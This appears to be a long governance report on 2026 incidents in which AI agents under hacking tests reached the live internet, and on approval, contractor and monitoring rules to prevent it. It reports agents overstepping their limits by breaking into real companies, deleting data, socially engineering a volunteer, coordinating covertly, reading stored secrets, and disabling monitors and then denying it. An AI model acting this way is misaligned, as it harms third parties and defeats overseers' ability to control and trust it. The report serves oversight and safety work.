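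In 10 of the runs, agents went beyond their task and took 19 actions on the live internet. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to pressure a volunteer into accepting it, but the volunteer refused. AISI found no evidence that the actions caused harm, but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

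The agents used internet access that AISI had chosen to give them and did not break out of the test environment, so this was mainly a failure of approval. AISI wrote that it had judged the risk of internet access acceptable for earlier generations of models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough" as the models improved. Internet access had become the default in these tests, so nobody had to argue for it.

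On 21 July, four days before the behaviour began, UK AISI published a post reporting that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A reviewer who had read that post and then received a request for open internet access might well have asked how a model could use that access to cheat, though the connection is easier to see in hindsight.

A reviewer could also have caught two problems in the instructions. The testers had not told the agents to avoid social engineering (deceiving people to get access) or limited their use of the internet, because this had not seemed necessary for models with safety training. According to Out-Law, the institute's technical report lists this omission as one of five possible contributing factors. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the task without going beyond its scope. AISI suspects that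 near-impossible tasks push models towards rule-breaking. However, some agents misbehaved even with the correct instructions, so fixing the prompt would have helped but not solved the whole problem.

AISI also had to work out afterwards which actions were out of bounds. OpenAI says the institute counted actions as unsanctioned because they involved real accounts and services outside the simulated network and the task did not require them. That test is sensible, and if AISI had written it down in July, engineers could have turned most of it into network rules.

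Outside experts criticised the supervision more than the decision to allow internet access. Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that the incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and AISI had different causes but shared a lack of monitoring. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, also faulted the monitoring but called AISI's experiment "good science and reasonable practice". His defence of the experiment has merit, since real attackers have internet access and a test without it may underrate a model. But the agents needed internet access to download tools, which did not require the ability to open accounts or write to strangers.

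### The pause and the new rules

AISI stopped the related tests within about an hour of the alarm and cut off internal access to its most capable models. It then paused its highest-risk cyber tests and promised that, before restarting them, it would tighten controls on internet access, set up monitoring of tests as they run, and reassess how it designs them.

The first change, which requires testers to justify internet access each time, matters most for approvals. AISI also said it was adding checks that each task is correctly specified and that an agent can solve it in the intended way. Its designers must assume that a capable model may try to go beyond its assigned task, and must limit in advance how far it could get.

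On 1 October, AISI reported in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it had made all three changes. Several of its teams had worked on security and on how the institute makes decisions about risk during testing, with help from the National Cyber Security Centre. It could now resume most of its evaluations, and it described the work so far as a first phase.

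The pause lasted about two months. That is a long time to go without the riskiest cyber tests when developers release new models every few weeks. A reviewer could have questioned the internet access in an afternoon. It is too early to know how well the new rule works, and the best early sign would be AISI rejecting some requests.

### Three procedures to borrow from

Biologists had formal review of dual-use research, which could help people cause harm as well as prevent it, before AI companies had testing units. Under a US policy that took effect in 2015, scientists who worked with any of 15 listed pathogens and toxins had to refer the project to a review committee at their institution. The committee checked for seven kinds of worrying result, such as making a disease spread more easily or resist a vaccine. If it found one and judged the work to be of concern, it drafted a plan to reduce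 the risk, which the federal agency funding the research had to approve. Committee members could not take part in decisions on their own projects. The government revised the policy in 2024. The policy's most useful feature for AI is the second decision-maker, which is outside the institution and controls the funding.

There is little evidence that this review prevents harm, partly because nobody can count the outbreaks that didn't happen. Its weaknesses are better known. One is that people can disagree about whose permission an experiment needs, even when everyone has followed some procedure. In 2022, researchers at Boston University combined parts of two coronavirus strains with the approval of the university's biosafety committee and the city's health commission. An official at the federal institute that had funded the group said she wished the group had told the institute first. The university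 replied that it had no obligation to, because it had paid for those experiments itself.

A list of pathogens is useful because scientists know roughly how dangerous each one is before the experiment, whereas a testing unit runs a cyber test to find out how dangerous an AI model is. A model can also search its surroundings for a misconfigured server, which a virus cannot do. Biology review is also slow. An institution had 90 days to submit its plan and the agency had another 60 to settle it, by which time an AI developer may have replaced the model.

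Penetration testers, whom companies hire to break into their own systems, work much faster. Before they start, they agree on written rules of engagement with the client, who decides what is in scope. SC Media's commentator says the rules usually cover targets, excluded systems, credentials, conditions for stopping, a duty to report any contact with live customer data, and terms for keeping and destroying evidence. Within those limits, the testers can work without asking for further approval.

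Long commercial use shows that this is practical, and testers have a strong personal reason to read the rules, since breaking into a system without permission is a crime. But testers can get into trouble even when they follow the rules. In 2019 officials of Iowa's state courts hired two testers to try to get into courthouses. A county sheriff arrested the pair inside one of them, on the grounds that the building belonged to the county and the state could not authorise a break-in. Prosecutors dropped the charges months later. An AI company faces the same problem whenever its model might touch someone else's server, because it cannot give permission on the owner's behalf.

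Unlike a human tester, a model doesn't risk a criminal record, and it may not recognize what the client obviously didn't intend. The SC Media commentator adds that rules of engagement depend on the test environment working as both parties think it does, and in several of the 2026 incidents it didn't. He suggests recording which version ran, with what settings, who approved it and what changed, as engineers do when they change live software. An approver can go further and withhold permission until an engineer has tried to reach off-limits addresses from inside the environment and failed.

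The third design is tiered review, which matches the amount of scrutiny to the risk. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) uses tiers in its rules on genetic engineering. Researchers can do some low-risk experiments without asking anyone, and can start others as soon as they notify their institution's biosafety committee. Riskier work has to wait for the committee's approval, and a small class also needs approval from the NIH director. Biologists have done an enormous amount of research under these rules since the first version in 1976, so tiers don't stop research. It is much harder to say how many accidents the rules have prevented.

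Commentator Ava Callegari, whose proposal appears in Diario TI's *Proponen evaluar agentes de IA*, would stage AI tests in a similar way. Agents would begin in simulated networks with made-up targets, then move to closely instrumented environments with authorised destinations and decoy data. They would reach real outside systems only in exceptional cases, with a list of destinations and human approval. Testers can learn much of what they want to know at the first stage. In September, UK AISI published an evaluation, run entirely in simulations, in which GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains more often than earlier OpenAI models.

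It is hard to decide which tier a test belongs in. Geneticists can start from an organism's known hazards, but nobody has yet measured those of a new model. The Frontier Model Forum ranks assessments by cost and strength of evidence, from quick benchmarks up to "threat simulations" that act out large parts of an attack. But a cheap automated cyber test with a live internet connection can be far more dangerous to run than an expensive biology exercise with human volunteers. It is safer to sort tests by what the agent could reach and which safeguards are off, and to assume that a new model is at least as capable as the best one before it.

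A developer can combine the three. Rules of engagement are the best model for the form, tiers for deciding how many people must read it, and biology review for requiring an outside signature on the riskiest tests.

### A completed approval

Suppose a developer has a new model called Heron. Its testers want to know whether Heron can take over a company's network without help, which the previous model could not do. After one round of changes, the approval reads as follows.

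| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Can Heron take control of a simulated network of 40 machines within 12 hours, without human help? |
| Model | Heron, snapshot 14. Cyber classifiers off; safety training and logging on. |
| Permitted targets | The 40 simulated machines, listed by address, and one internal server holding copies of 300 software tools. |
| Permitted actions | Any attack on the 40 machines. Downloads only from the tool server. No contact with people and no new accounts anywhere. |
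| People with access | Four named testers. Two named security engineers may read the transcripts. |
| Worst plausible harm | Heron finds a flaw in the tool server, reaches the internet and breaks into another company. |
| Approver | The deputy head of information security, who does not report to research. |
| Expiry | After 30 runs or 14 days, or on any change to the model or the network. |
| Conditions for stopping | Heron attacks the tool server or tries to reach an unlisted address; Heron obtains a password that the testers did not plant; the monitoring fails. |

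The entry under worst plausible harm resembles a real incident. SC Media reports that the OpenAI models that reached Hugging Face in July escaped through an unknown flaw in a server that supplied software packages to the test. The approver therefore asks for two checks before the first run. An engineer from outside the test team must attack the tool server and try to escape through it, and someone must solve the task by the intended route to show that it is possible.

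The testers also asked for open internet access, arguing that a real attacker could search for tools and that Heron would score too low without it. The approver refuses. The testers can name nearly all the tools Heron is likely to need, and those are already on the internal server. If the testers lost control of Heron on the open internet, it would put strangers at risk who had not agreed to take part, and the developer has no right to agree for them.

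Refusing open internet access may lower Heron's score, because Heron might have found a tool online that nobody thought of. The approver therefore asks the testers to log every request for a missing tool and to report the final score as a possible underestimate. If several runs fail for lack of the same tool, the testers can add it to the server and ask for a new approval, without giving Heron open internet access.

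### Delay and rubber stamps

Testers have good reason to fear a slow reviewer. OpenAI's August warning about Astra's cyber abilities rested partly on tests run over the previous few days, and a review on the biologists' timetable would have delayed those tests until after Christmas. Skipping a test is also dangerous, because the company may then release or keep using a model it doesn't understand. Some people worry instead that approval will become a formality, since a reviewer who gets 60 forms a week will soon sign them without reading them.

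More forms make both problems worse, so the reviewer should receive fewer of them. Developers run too many tests for anyone to approve each one individually. Exam questions and sealed simulations can run under a standing approval that covers a class of tests for, say, three months. A test like Heron's, with safeguards off and some connection to another system, can go to one reviewer who has to answer within a working day. If the reviewer misses the deadline, the request should go to a deputy rather than be approved by default. Only tests that could reach real outside systems need a second signature from outside the research organisation and the consent of the target's owner. Few tests should need this, and those that do can wait a week.

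Tiers can also fail. AISI's internet access had become, in effect, a standing approval for something that belonged in the top tier. Testers also usually choose the tier for their own work, and they will be tempted to choose the one with the quickest approval. The boundaries should therefore depend on facts that someone else can check, such as whether a machine in the test environment can reach an outside address, and standing approvals should lapse with every new model.

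The company can fairly easily check whether review has become a formality by counting how many requests the reviewer has refused or changed. A reviewer who has approved 100 out of 100 requests unchanged probably isn't reading the forms, though their colleagues may be exceptionally careful. The company can also occasionally submit a request with a deliberate mistake, such as a target address that belongs to a real business, and see whether the reviewer approves it.

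## Testing through outside contractors

The approver in the Heron example could send an engineer to attack the tool server because the developer owned it. In many tests, an outside contractor owns the test environment. The developer still chooses the model and decides which safeguards to remove, but the contractor builds the network, invents the targets and often helps run the test. The approver then has to rely on the contractor's description of the network.

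Developers hire these firms partly for variety. Anthropic began its cyber tests in February 2025 with a single set of 40 exercises, and says outside partners provide an independent assessment and more diverse scenarios than it could build alone. Contractors are also fast. Irregular, a start-up with offices in Israel and the US, tests models for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. According to Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, it typically has 48 to 72 hours to complete an evaluation and runs at least thousands of simulations before a release. In one scenario, the model helps a malicious employee get into a medium-sized company's database. A convincing fake company takes a lot of work to build, and a contractor can spread the cost over several customers. The contractor is only partly independent, though, because the developer pays it and can hire another firm to test its next model.

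### The incidents at Irregular

On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic began searching its records for similar incidents. That day it found signs that Claude had reached the internet during tests, and it stopped all its cyber evaluations. By 24 July its review of 141,006 runs had identified three incidents, across six runs, in which Claude had broken into the real systems of three organisations. The earliest dated from April. All six runs involved Irregular's test environments. Anthropic notified Irregular and the three organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July.

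Anthropic had told Claude in its prompt that it was offline. In the first incident, four of the runs hit the same real company through the kind of name mix-up described in the last section. Anthropic later added that the model had downloaded the company's user data in bulk and deleted records. The second incident was the malicious software package described earlier, which also gave Claude a way into a security company's database. In the third, a research model scanned about 9,000 targets, broke into one company's application, and stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

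The July count missed a fourth incident, from January 2026. Anthropic found it in August while assembling transcripts for an outside review, in a batch with internet access that its first search had overlooked. This brought the total to seven runs. According to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models' 'biased reasoning'*, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally disabled its own target. It tried eight times to exit the task, failed, and then broke into a third party's machine. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts from its tests and training and found no other case as serious.

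Other customers had the same problem. Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July that OpenAI's models had also reached the internet and exploited a real website. Meta confirmed a similar case in early August. In September Google confirmed that Gemini had got into three companies' systems in May, guessing a password in one case and using credentials it found online in the other two (The Irish Times, *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies*, 2026).

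### What each company could have caught

Anthropic blamed both a misunderstanding with Irregular and a misconfiguration. If the companies had agreed in writing that the network would be sealed, Irregular broke that agreement, but if they had never settled the question, they share the blame. Which of these happened is unclear from the published accounts. Irregular now plans a clearer process for documenting each test's setup and assumptions with its customers, which suggests that the old process left room for doubt. Meta's spokesperson blamed Irregular more directly, calling the fault "a misconfiguration by Irregular" (quoted in Willison, 2026, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*).

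Irregular was in the best position to catch the open connection. One of its engineers could have found it by trying to open a public website from inside the test environment. Irregular also usually checks whether a fictional company's name belongs to a real one, but it missed this match because the domain was not widely known.

Anthropic could have run the same connection test or asked Irregular for proof that somebody had. Anthropic also held the transcripts. Its reviewers found the three incidents within about a day of starting, so it could have found the April ones months earlier if it had looked. Anthropic admitted in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts after the fact, which could easily miss six runs among 141,006. It had also been "largely relying on a single layer of defense", the configuration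 of the environment, which another company controlled in these tests.

Four developers shared one contractor, Irregular, so a weakness in its controls affected all of them. Sharing also helped a warning reach OpenAI, which Irregular notified two days after hearing from Anthropic. A strict confidentiality clause could have delayed that warning, so the contract should explicitly allow the contractor to tell its other customers about a fault.

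### Irregular's account

Irregular reported on 14 August that incidents had occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after the model had taken hundreds of turns. It also argued that the logs are hard to monitor because a hacking test is full of suspicious activity by design. That is fair, but it applies much less to checking whether a machine can reach the internet. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reported that Irregular had cut off internet access for all the models it tests until it has a new process for containing them.

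Security experts criticized Irregular's postmortem. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over 'spin' in AI hacking postmortem* noted that the post gave no total number of incidents. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, added that it gave no dates, named no one responsible for the repairs and included no criteria by which outsiders could check them. He also objected to Irregular's claim that the disclosures concerned one issue and were "not materially separate incidents", saying that several incidents can have the same cause.

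Irregular's and Anthropic's accounts also conflict on how many test scenarios were involved. Irregular traced the issue to a single scenario, but Anthropic wrote that each of its three July incidents involved a different scenario. If Anthropic is right, disabling one scenario would not have been enough, and cutting internet access everywhere was the safer response. Before using Irregular's environments again, a customer should ask for a list of every scenario that had an open connection, with dates.

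### Operational failure or alignment failure

In July Anthropic judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. People had set up the tests badly, and the models had, arguably reasonably, mistaken real systems for simulated ones. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, similarly read the four developers' cases as a problem of supplier management more than of model capability.

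This view has considerable merit. Anthropic still believes that none of its incidents would have happened if the environments had been sealed as intended, and the models used basic techniques and stuck to the task of finding the flag. But Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that the company was real and continued the attack, so a false belief that everything was simulated cannot explain its behaviour in those runs.

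By 31 August, Anthropic was describing two alignment problems in addition to the security failure: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. On 9 September, it conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude had said.

Its experiments with Claude Mythos 5, the model that uploaded the malicious package, support the correction. Researchers showed fresh copies of the model the results it had received during the incident, one result at a time. The copies classified 79% of the results as evidence of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly identified the system as real at only about 1% of its steps. The researchers also replayed parts of the run with stronger signs that the internet was real. Mythos 5 acknowledged the possibility more often but kept attacking at much the same rate.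 It gave up its original route only when they inserted an unambiguous statement that the host was live on the public internet, and in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated way to upload the package instead.

Anthropic also found a mistake of its own that no contractor could have caught. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with exercises designed to teach the model appropriate boundaries and one without. It released the version without them, largely because employees found it much more usable. The two versions seemed similar in alignment tests at the time. Anthropic now says that removing the exercises was a mistake and probably contributed to the model's unusually poor behaviour.

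Mythos 5 behaved badly in two organisations' test environments, only one of which had a faulty setup. In the other, UK AISI's July test, AISI had opened the internet connection deliberately. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* reports the findings that AISI and Anthropic published on 23 October. Mythos 5 continued its attack even after AISI's investigators told it that the target was a real person unrelated to the test. When Anthropic replayed the run from one point, the model began the attack 83% of the time, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models.

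Anthropic's July judgement was right about why the models could reach strangers' systems, but it understated how much the models' own behaviour contributed to the harm. This matters for accountability because a contractor can share the developer's responsibility for an operational failure but not for an alignment failure. Neither company should make the final decision about which kind of failure occurred.

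Anthropic has engaged METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, to investigate all four incidents. The agreement gives METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and to employees, who may share confidential information. It runs for an initial eight weeks, which the two sides can extend. Anthropic announced the agreement on 9 September, but METR had listed no report on the incidents among its updates by 23 November. On 5 November METR published a report on Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, but The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes it as separate from the investigation.

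METR also runs model evaluations, and in August it reported that an initial scan of them had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties (METR, 2026). That is reassuring, but Anthropic's first search missed a batch of transcripts, so a customer should ask what METR's scan covered.

### Anthropic's conditions as contractual duties

Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of its unreleased models after the incidents. On 31 August it said it had asked every organisation testing those models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices. The tests have resumed on those terms, and Anthropic says it follows the same practices internally.

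By default, the test environment may connect only to the model itself, and someone must confirm this before every evaluation. The contractor should also check that the task is solvable and have the model try to escape under close human supervision. If a test needs internet access, Anthropic and the contractor must first determine whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that exceeds its scope.

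Every prompt must state the permitted targets, actions and network boundaries. Anthropic wants these phrased as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", because a statement that there is no internet access may be false. Contractors still need a sealed network, because a model may not follow even a clear instruction. In Anthropic's replays, Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when a reminder of the scope came immediately before its next step, but only 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier.

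The contractor must also watch each run continuously, using a monitor that is given the scope and covers the model's reasoning, actions and network activity. If the model goes out of scope, the monitor should end the run and alert a human. The contract should name that person and a deputy, since a run may continue overnight.

These conditions would have addressed most of what went wrong at Irregular. As published, though, they are things partners "should" do, in some cases only "ideally", and a contractor with 48 hours to deliver may well skip the optional parts. They also don't specify who checks the contractor's work or what happens if it skips a step. The contract should also cover how to handle credentials and how the company and contractor notify each other of incidents, both of which are on OpenAI's list of matters to review with its outside testers.

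The table below lists duties based on the conditions and on the mistakes at Irregular. For most of them, one company performs the duty and the other checks it.

| Duty | Who performs it | Who checks it | Record that proves it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write down the test's setup, including any internet access | Contractor's test lead | Developer's test lead | A dated setup sheet that both have signed |
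| Verify before each evaluation that the network matches the sheet | Contractor's engineer | Developer's security engineer, who tries to reach an outside address | A log of the attempts and their results |
| Check fictional names against real companies and domains | Contractor, again before each evaluation | Developer's tester, who repeats the search | Both sets of dated search results |
| Confirm that the task is solvable and that the model can quit | A contractor employee who did not build the task | Developer's tester | A completed solution and a successful trial of the exit |
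| State the scope in the prompt | Developer's test lead | Contractor, who compares it with the setup sheet | The final prompt, stored with the sheet |
| Monitor every run, end it if it leaves its scope, and alert a human | Contractor's named duty officer | Developer, who stages a harmless violation without warning | The alert, the time the run ended and the officer's reply |
| Review the transcripts afterwards | Developer | Contractor, who compares the findings with its network logs | A list of all runs, with the reviewer and result for each |
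| Report a fault to the other company and to other affected customers | Whichever company finds it; the contractor tells its other customers | The security heads of both companies | Dated notices and acknowledgements |

The developer can enforce most of this by withholding the model until it has the signed setup sheet and the network log. It should also start counting the 48 hours only after the checks are complete, so a careful contractor doesn't miss its deadline. The contractor needs the right to refuse a test if the developer's prompt contradicts the setup sheet.

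The contract can also settle which company pays for any damage, but it can't bind the victims. Ilia Kolochenko, a cybersecurity lawyer, told SC Media that once a victim files a criminal complaint, prosecutors must investigate. The records in the last column would then be either company's best evidence of what it did to prevent the break-in.

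## Watching a test and having the authority to stop it

Approvals and contracts set limits before a test begins. Once the test is running, somebody has to notice when a model exceeds those limits and be able to stop the test or quickly reach someone who can. In July 2026, OpenAI models taking the ExploitGym hacking test left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI staff had seen signs of trouble more than six weeks earlier.

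On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report that gives dates for what its staff saw and decided. The last column of this table shows the time since 11 July, when the break-in began.

| Date | What OpenAI's staff saw or did | Time from the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team sees an agent exchanging messages with others, and cases of forbidden internet access | 46 days before |
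| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert; on-call staff advise that the test need not stop | 14 days before |
| 4–6 July | A server fails; responders find that agents had taken control of it, then rebuild it | 5 to 7 days before |
| 7 July | Cyber tests resume | 4 days before |
| 11–13 July | Nobody notices the break-in | – |
| 19 July | A security tool raises another alert; staff begin stopping the test five and a half hours later | 8 days after |

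### The May observation

The activity in May came mostly from training exercises, and in many of them the agents were supposed to work alone and offline. They had begun leaving notes for each other on a server that supplied them with software, using it as a message board. In its account, OpenAI does not say which team noticed this or whom that team told. The team could presumably have asked for the training to stop, but the leaders who dealt with the July outage did not know about the message board.

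OpenAI had a channel for such reports. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* describes an AI Safety Incident Response Plan, under which employees can report a possible incident and others assess how serious it is. A separate plan covers cybersecurity incidents. An agent that leaves notes for other agents doesn't obviously fall under either plan, and OpenAI later acknowledged that such behaviour may not fit the usual categories. Staff may also have been used to similar behaviour, since models often cheat on training tasks and OpenAI routinely patches the loopholes.

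The delay also affected the model that later led the break-in. OpenAI trained it while agents could use the message board and reach the internet. In one training run that contributed to the model, agents probed their surroundings more and more, and sometimes earned a reward for it. If somebody had halted the training in May, the model would have had less practice at this.

### The June alert

The next recorded warning came 32 days later, on 27 June, when a security tool detected scanning inside OpenAI's research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym test in which agents were using the server as a message board and as a route to other machines. The on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop.

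These people knew the most important facts and could have recommended a halt. OpenAI does not say why they decided against one, or who received their advice. One likely reason is that models are supposed to scan networks in a hacking test, so the alert may have looked like a sign that the test was working. The responders may also have thought the behaviour was new. If they had known about the May observation, they would have recognised that it had already gone on for a month. They also seem to have missed that agents had taken administrator control of the server the day before, since OpenAI's account first mentions that discovery on 5 July.

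Stopping that run alone would not have prevented the break-in, because OpenAI launched the runs that caused it from 7 July onwards. But somebody would then have had to decide whether it was safe to start again, and would have had two weeks to do so.

### Repair and restart

Late on 4 July, the agents' activity overloaded the server and it failed. Responders opened a security incident the next day, took the server offline and revoked the agents' credentials. By 6 July they had blocked the route the agents had used to gain control, rebuilt the server and told its maker about the flaw. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July.

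According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the message board at the time, or understand the significance of the agents' communication. Yet on-call responders had identified the message board eight days before the incident opened. If both statements are right, the information reached the response organisation but did not reach its leaders. This failure is harder to excuse than the one in May, but easier to fix. Whoever opens an incident about a server could be required to first read every recent alert about that server.

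Without that history, the incident looked like a server problem, so the engineers rebuilt the server, which happened to wipe the message board as well. The agents then went back to the same kind of test, still with reduced safeguards and the same motive to cheat. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the July incident. A reviewer who had asked why the agents were misbehaving might have removed those tasks before allowing a restart.

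Another sign came on 6 July, when the rebuilt server rejected three attempts to reach outside addresses through it. An attempt succeeded about 35 hours later, just after midnight UTC on 8 July. If agents made the earlier attempts, an alarm triggered by failures as well as successes would have given OpenAI time to act. OpenAI does not say in its account who approved the restart, which was the last recorded human decision about the tests before the break-in.

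### The break-in and the shutdown

OpenAI already had monitors that read models' reasoning and actions during many of its main training runs and most of its internal coding work, but its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that they did not run on these tests. The company had considered training and internal use riskier, because models doing that work could have access to tools, networks and sensitive systems. It presumably thought a sealed test environment was safer.

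A monitor reading the agents' reasoning would have found plenty of evidence of the attack. One agent wrote that it was attacking an outside company and that this was "arguably unauthorized", and others refused to take part because they considered the attack unethical. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 700 of the about 1,200 agents on the message board joined the attack.

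From 11 to 13 July, the people at OpenAI who could have stopped the test did not know anything was wrong. Hugging Face announced a security incident on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the incident had affected OpenAI's data. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that the monitoring had also failed to alert the researchers running the test.

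The alert that led to a shutdown came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, 22 days after the June alert. It concerned unusual use of credentials inside OpenAI, and responders had to trace it to ExploitGym. At 14:43, agents read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets, such as keys and access credentials. Some of these belonged to the sensors of the security tool that had raised the alert. Responders began stopping the runs at 17:37.

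It took much longer to stop the model everywhere. OpenAI had blocked new ExploitGym launches by 20 July, and by 23 July staff reported that they had shut down all work involving that family of models. On 29 July they found another version still running. OpenAI is now building a tool that can halt every run of a given test or type of agent. A company should have such a tool before it needs one, and should rehearse with it at randomly chosen hours, timing how long it takes to stop every run of one model.

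### OpenAI's new rules

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) set out a new procedure on 18 August. Detectors continuously check the model's internal activity as it writes. They pass anything suspicious to slower, more thorough automated investigators, which examine the model's reasoning and actions. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of the system flagging a concern. If a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

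The 30-minute goal for alerts starts when the system flags something, so it doesn't limit how long a model can misbehave before then. The 30-minute limit for staff is more useful because it requires them to have enough reason to let a test continue, whereas in June they seem to have asked whether there was enough reason to stop it.

OpenAI also promised to define more clearly who may pause or end a test, isolate systems, contact affected parties and approve a restart. It has not published which posts hold these powers. In August it was also working on a system to end a test automatically if the people it pages do not respond within a short time. OpenAI eventually wants shutdown to be fully automatic for severe problems.

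Suppose these rules had applied on 27 June and the security tool had flagged the scanning at noon. Staff should have received the alert by 12:30 and would have had until 13:00 to show that it was false. They could not have done so, because their own investigation found that agents were communicating without permission and moving through the network. The test would have stopped by 13:00, and a named person would have had to approve the restart.

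It might not have gone so smoothly. The published half-hour rule applies to the system that reads models' reasoning, but the June alert came from an ordinary security tool. OpenAI is drafting wider triggers for escalation that would have covered the June case, including attempts to get round a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents. But somebody could still have called the alert a false alarm, because agents in a hacking test are supposed to scan networks.

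The rule therefore needs a definition of a false alarm. An alarm should count as false only if the flagged action did not happen or the test's written scope allowed it. With an approval like Heron's, which lists every permitted target by address, a responder could often check this in minutes. The guide NIST, NSA and CISA published in October also helps. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra agent removed monitor, then lied*, it defines a control incident as significant uninstructed actions by agents that compromise the operator's task limits or means of oversight. The message board fits that definition even though it had not yet harmed anyone outside OpenAI.

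On 19 July, a half-hour limit would have required a pause by 12:33, more than two hours before the agents read the secrets. But the responders did not yet know which activity to pause. The rule should also require staff to pause every run that can reach the affected system if they can't tell which run is responsible.

OpenAI estimates in hindsight that its current monitoring, had it been running in July, would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. For its retrospective review, the company had tuned its monitors to catch the kinds of behaviour involved in this incident. If the current monitors include those changes, the estimate probably overstates how effective they are.

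Some evidence also suggests that the new protections can fail. DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, which carries a New York Times article, reports that in September OpenAI disclosed that a newer model had got past its new safeguards and reached the internet. A review then found other unauthorised connections that nobody had detected.

The estimate is still plausible because the agents wrote so openly about what they were doing. But a day's warning would not have helped if the person who received it had reacted as the on-call staff did in June, when OpenAI had 14 days.

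### False alarms and dismissed flags

A monitor that watches thousands of runs will produce false alarms even if it is rarely wrong. Suppose a developer makes 20,000 runs in a week and two go badly wrong. Its monitor catches both but also wrongly flags one in every 200 runs. Staff then receive about 102 alarms, 100 of them false, and would spend 51 hours investigating them at half an hour each. By the fortieth alarm, a tired engineer will expect the next one to be false, since about 98% of them are.

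A second automated check can help. If it removes nine in ten false alarms and keeps both real ones, staff receive 12 alarms, each of which deserves attention. OpenAI's detectors and investigators work this way. The company estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the activity it watches, although the figure varies a lot between tasks. The second check will sometimes dismiss a real problem, so a person should regularly review a sample of the alarms it has dismissed.

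The response should also be proportionate. In its published form, an ExploitGym run lasts at most two hours, so pausing one by mistake causes little delay. Pausing every test in the week before a launch is very disruptive, and if that is the only option, staff will be reluctant to do anything.

On-call engineers become more reluctant to stop a test when they have heard that managers want the results quickly. According to the article in DT Next, two employees emailed top executives months before the break-in to say that OpenAI was not adequately monitoring tests of its newest models. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company takes security concerns seriously and has internal channels for reporting safety issues.

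A company can reduce the pressure by making it easier to stop a test than to dismiss an alarm. Anyone who dismisses an alarm as false should have to sign the decision and write down the reason. If the alarm concerns a security boundary, a second person from outside the testing unit should have to agree. The company should also promise in writing that nobody will suffer for stopping a test that turns out to be harmless, and managers should thank the first few people who do it.

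### Who can stop and who can restart

Any tester, on-call engineer or contractor's duty officer should be able to stop a run without asking permission. A mistaken stop costs the company some time, while a mistaken decision to continue may harm people who never agreed to take part. Restarting should be harder, because in July the restart returned the agents to a problem that nobody had understood. A developer could write its rules along these lines:

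| What a monitor or a person sees | What happens at once | Who can approve a restart |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating within the permitted targets | The run continues and a tester logs the behaviour that day | No restart needed |
| A blocked attempt to reach an unlisted address | The run pauses and on-call staff have 30 minutes to explain it | The on-call security lead |
| Communication between separate runs, or any unauthorised outside connection | Every run of that test stops | The person who approved the test, after an engineer from outside the unit has tried to defeat the repair |
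| A monitor or log goes silent | The affected runs stop automatically | The on-call security lead, once the monitor works again |
| Signs that a model has entered a real organisation's systems | Every run of that model stops and loses its network connections | A senior executive outside research |

Under these rules, the responders' findings on 27 June would have stopped every ExploitGym run. The person considering a restart would have needed to understand how the agents were communicating and to have evidence that they could no longer do so.

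The stop command must also work when the models gain control of part of the system. On 19 July, agents had administrator access to the cluster of machines that ran their test environments. A command sent through a cluster like that may fail, so responders need a way to cut the network from somewhere the test cannot reach.

### Keeping monitors and records out of reach

In October, two OpenAI agents weakened the systems that monitored them. Both were doing internal coding jobs, not dangerous-capability tests, and OpenAI detected each incident the same day. On 3 October, an agent repairing a testing system switched off alerts to the security team because a researcher had earlier told it not to send messages. Three days later, another agent removed a monitor while copying code from one program to another, then denied it. The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*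 (2026) reports that both agents had considered whether to keep the monitoring but took routine coding instructions as permission to weaken it.

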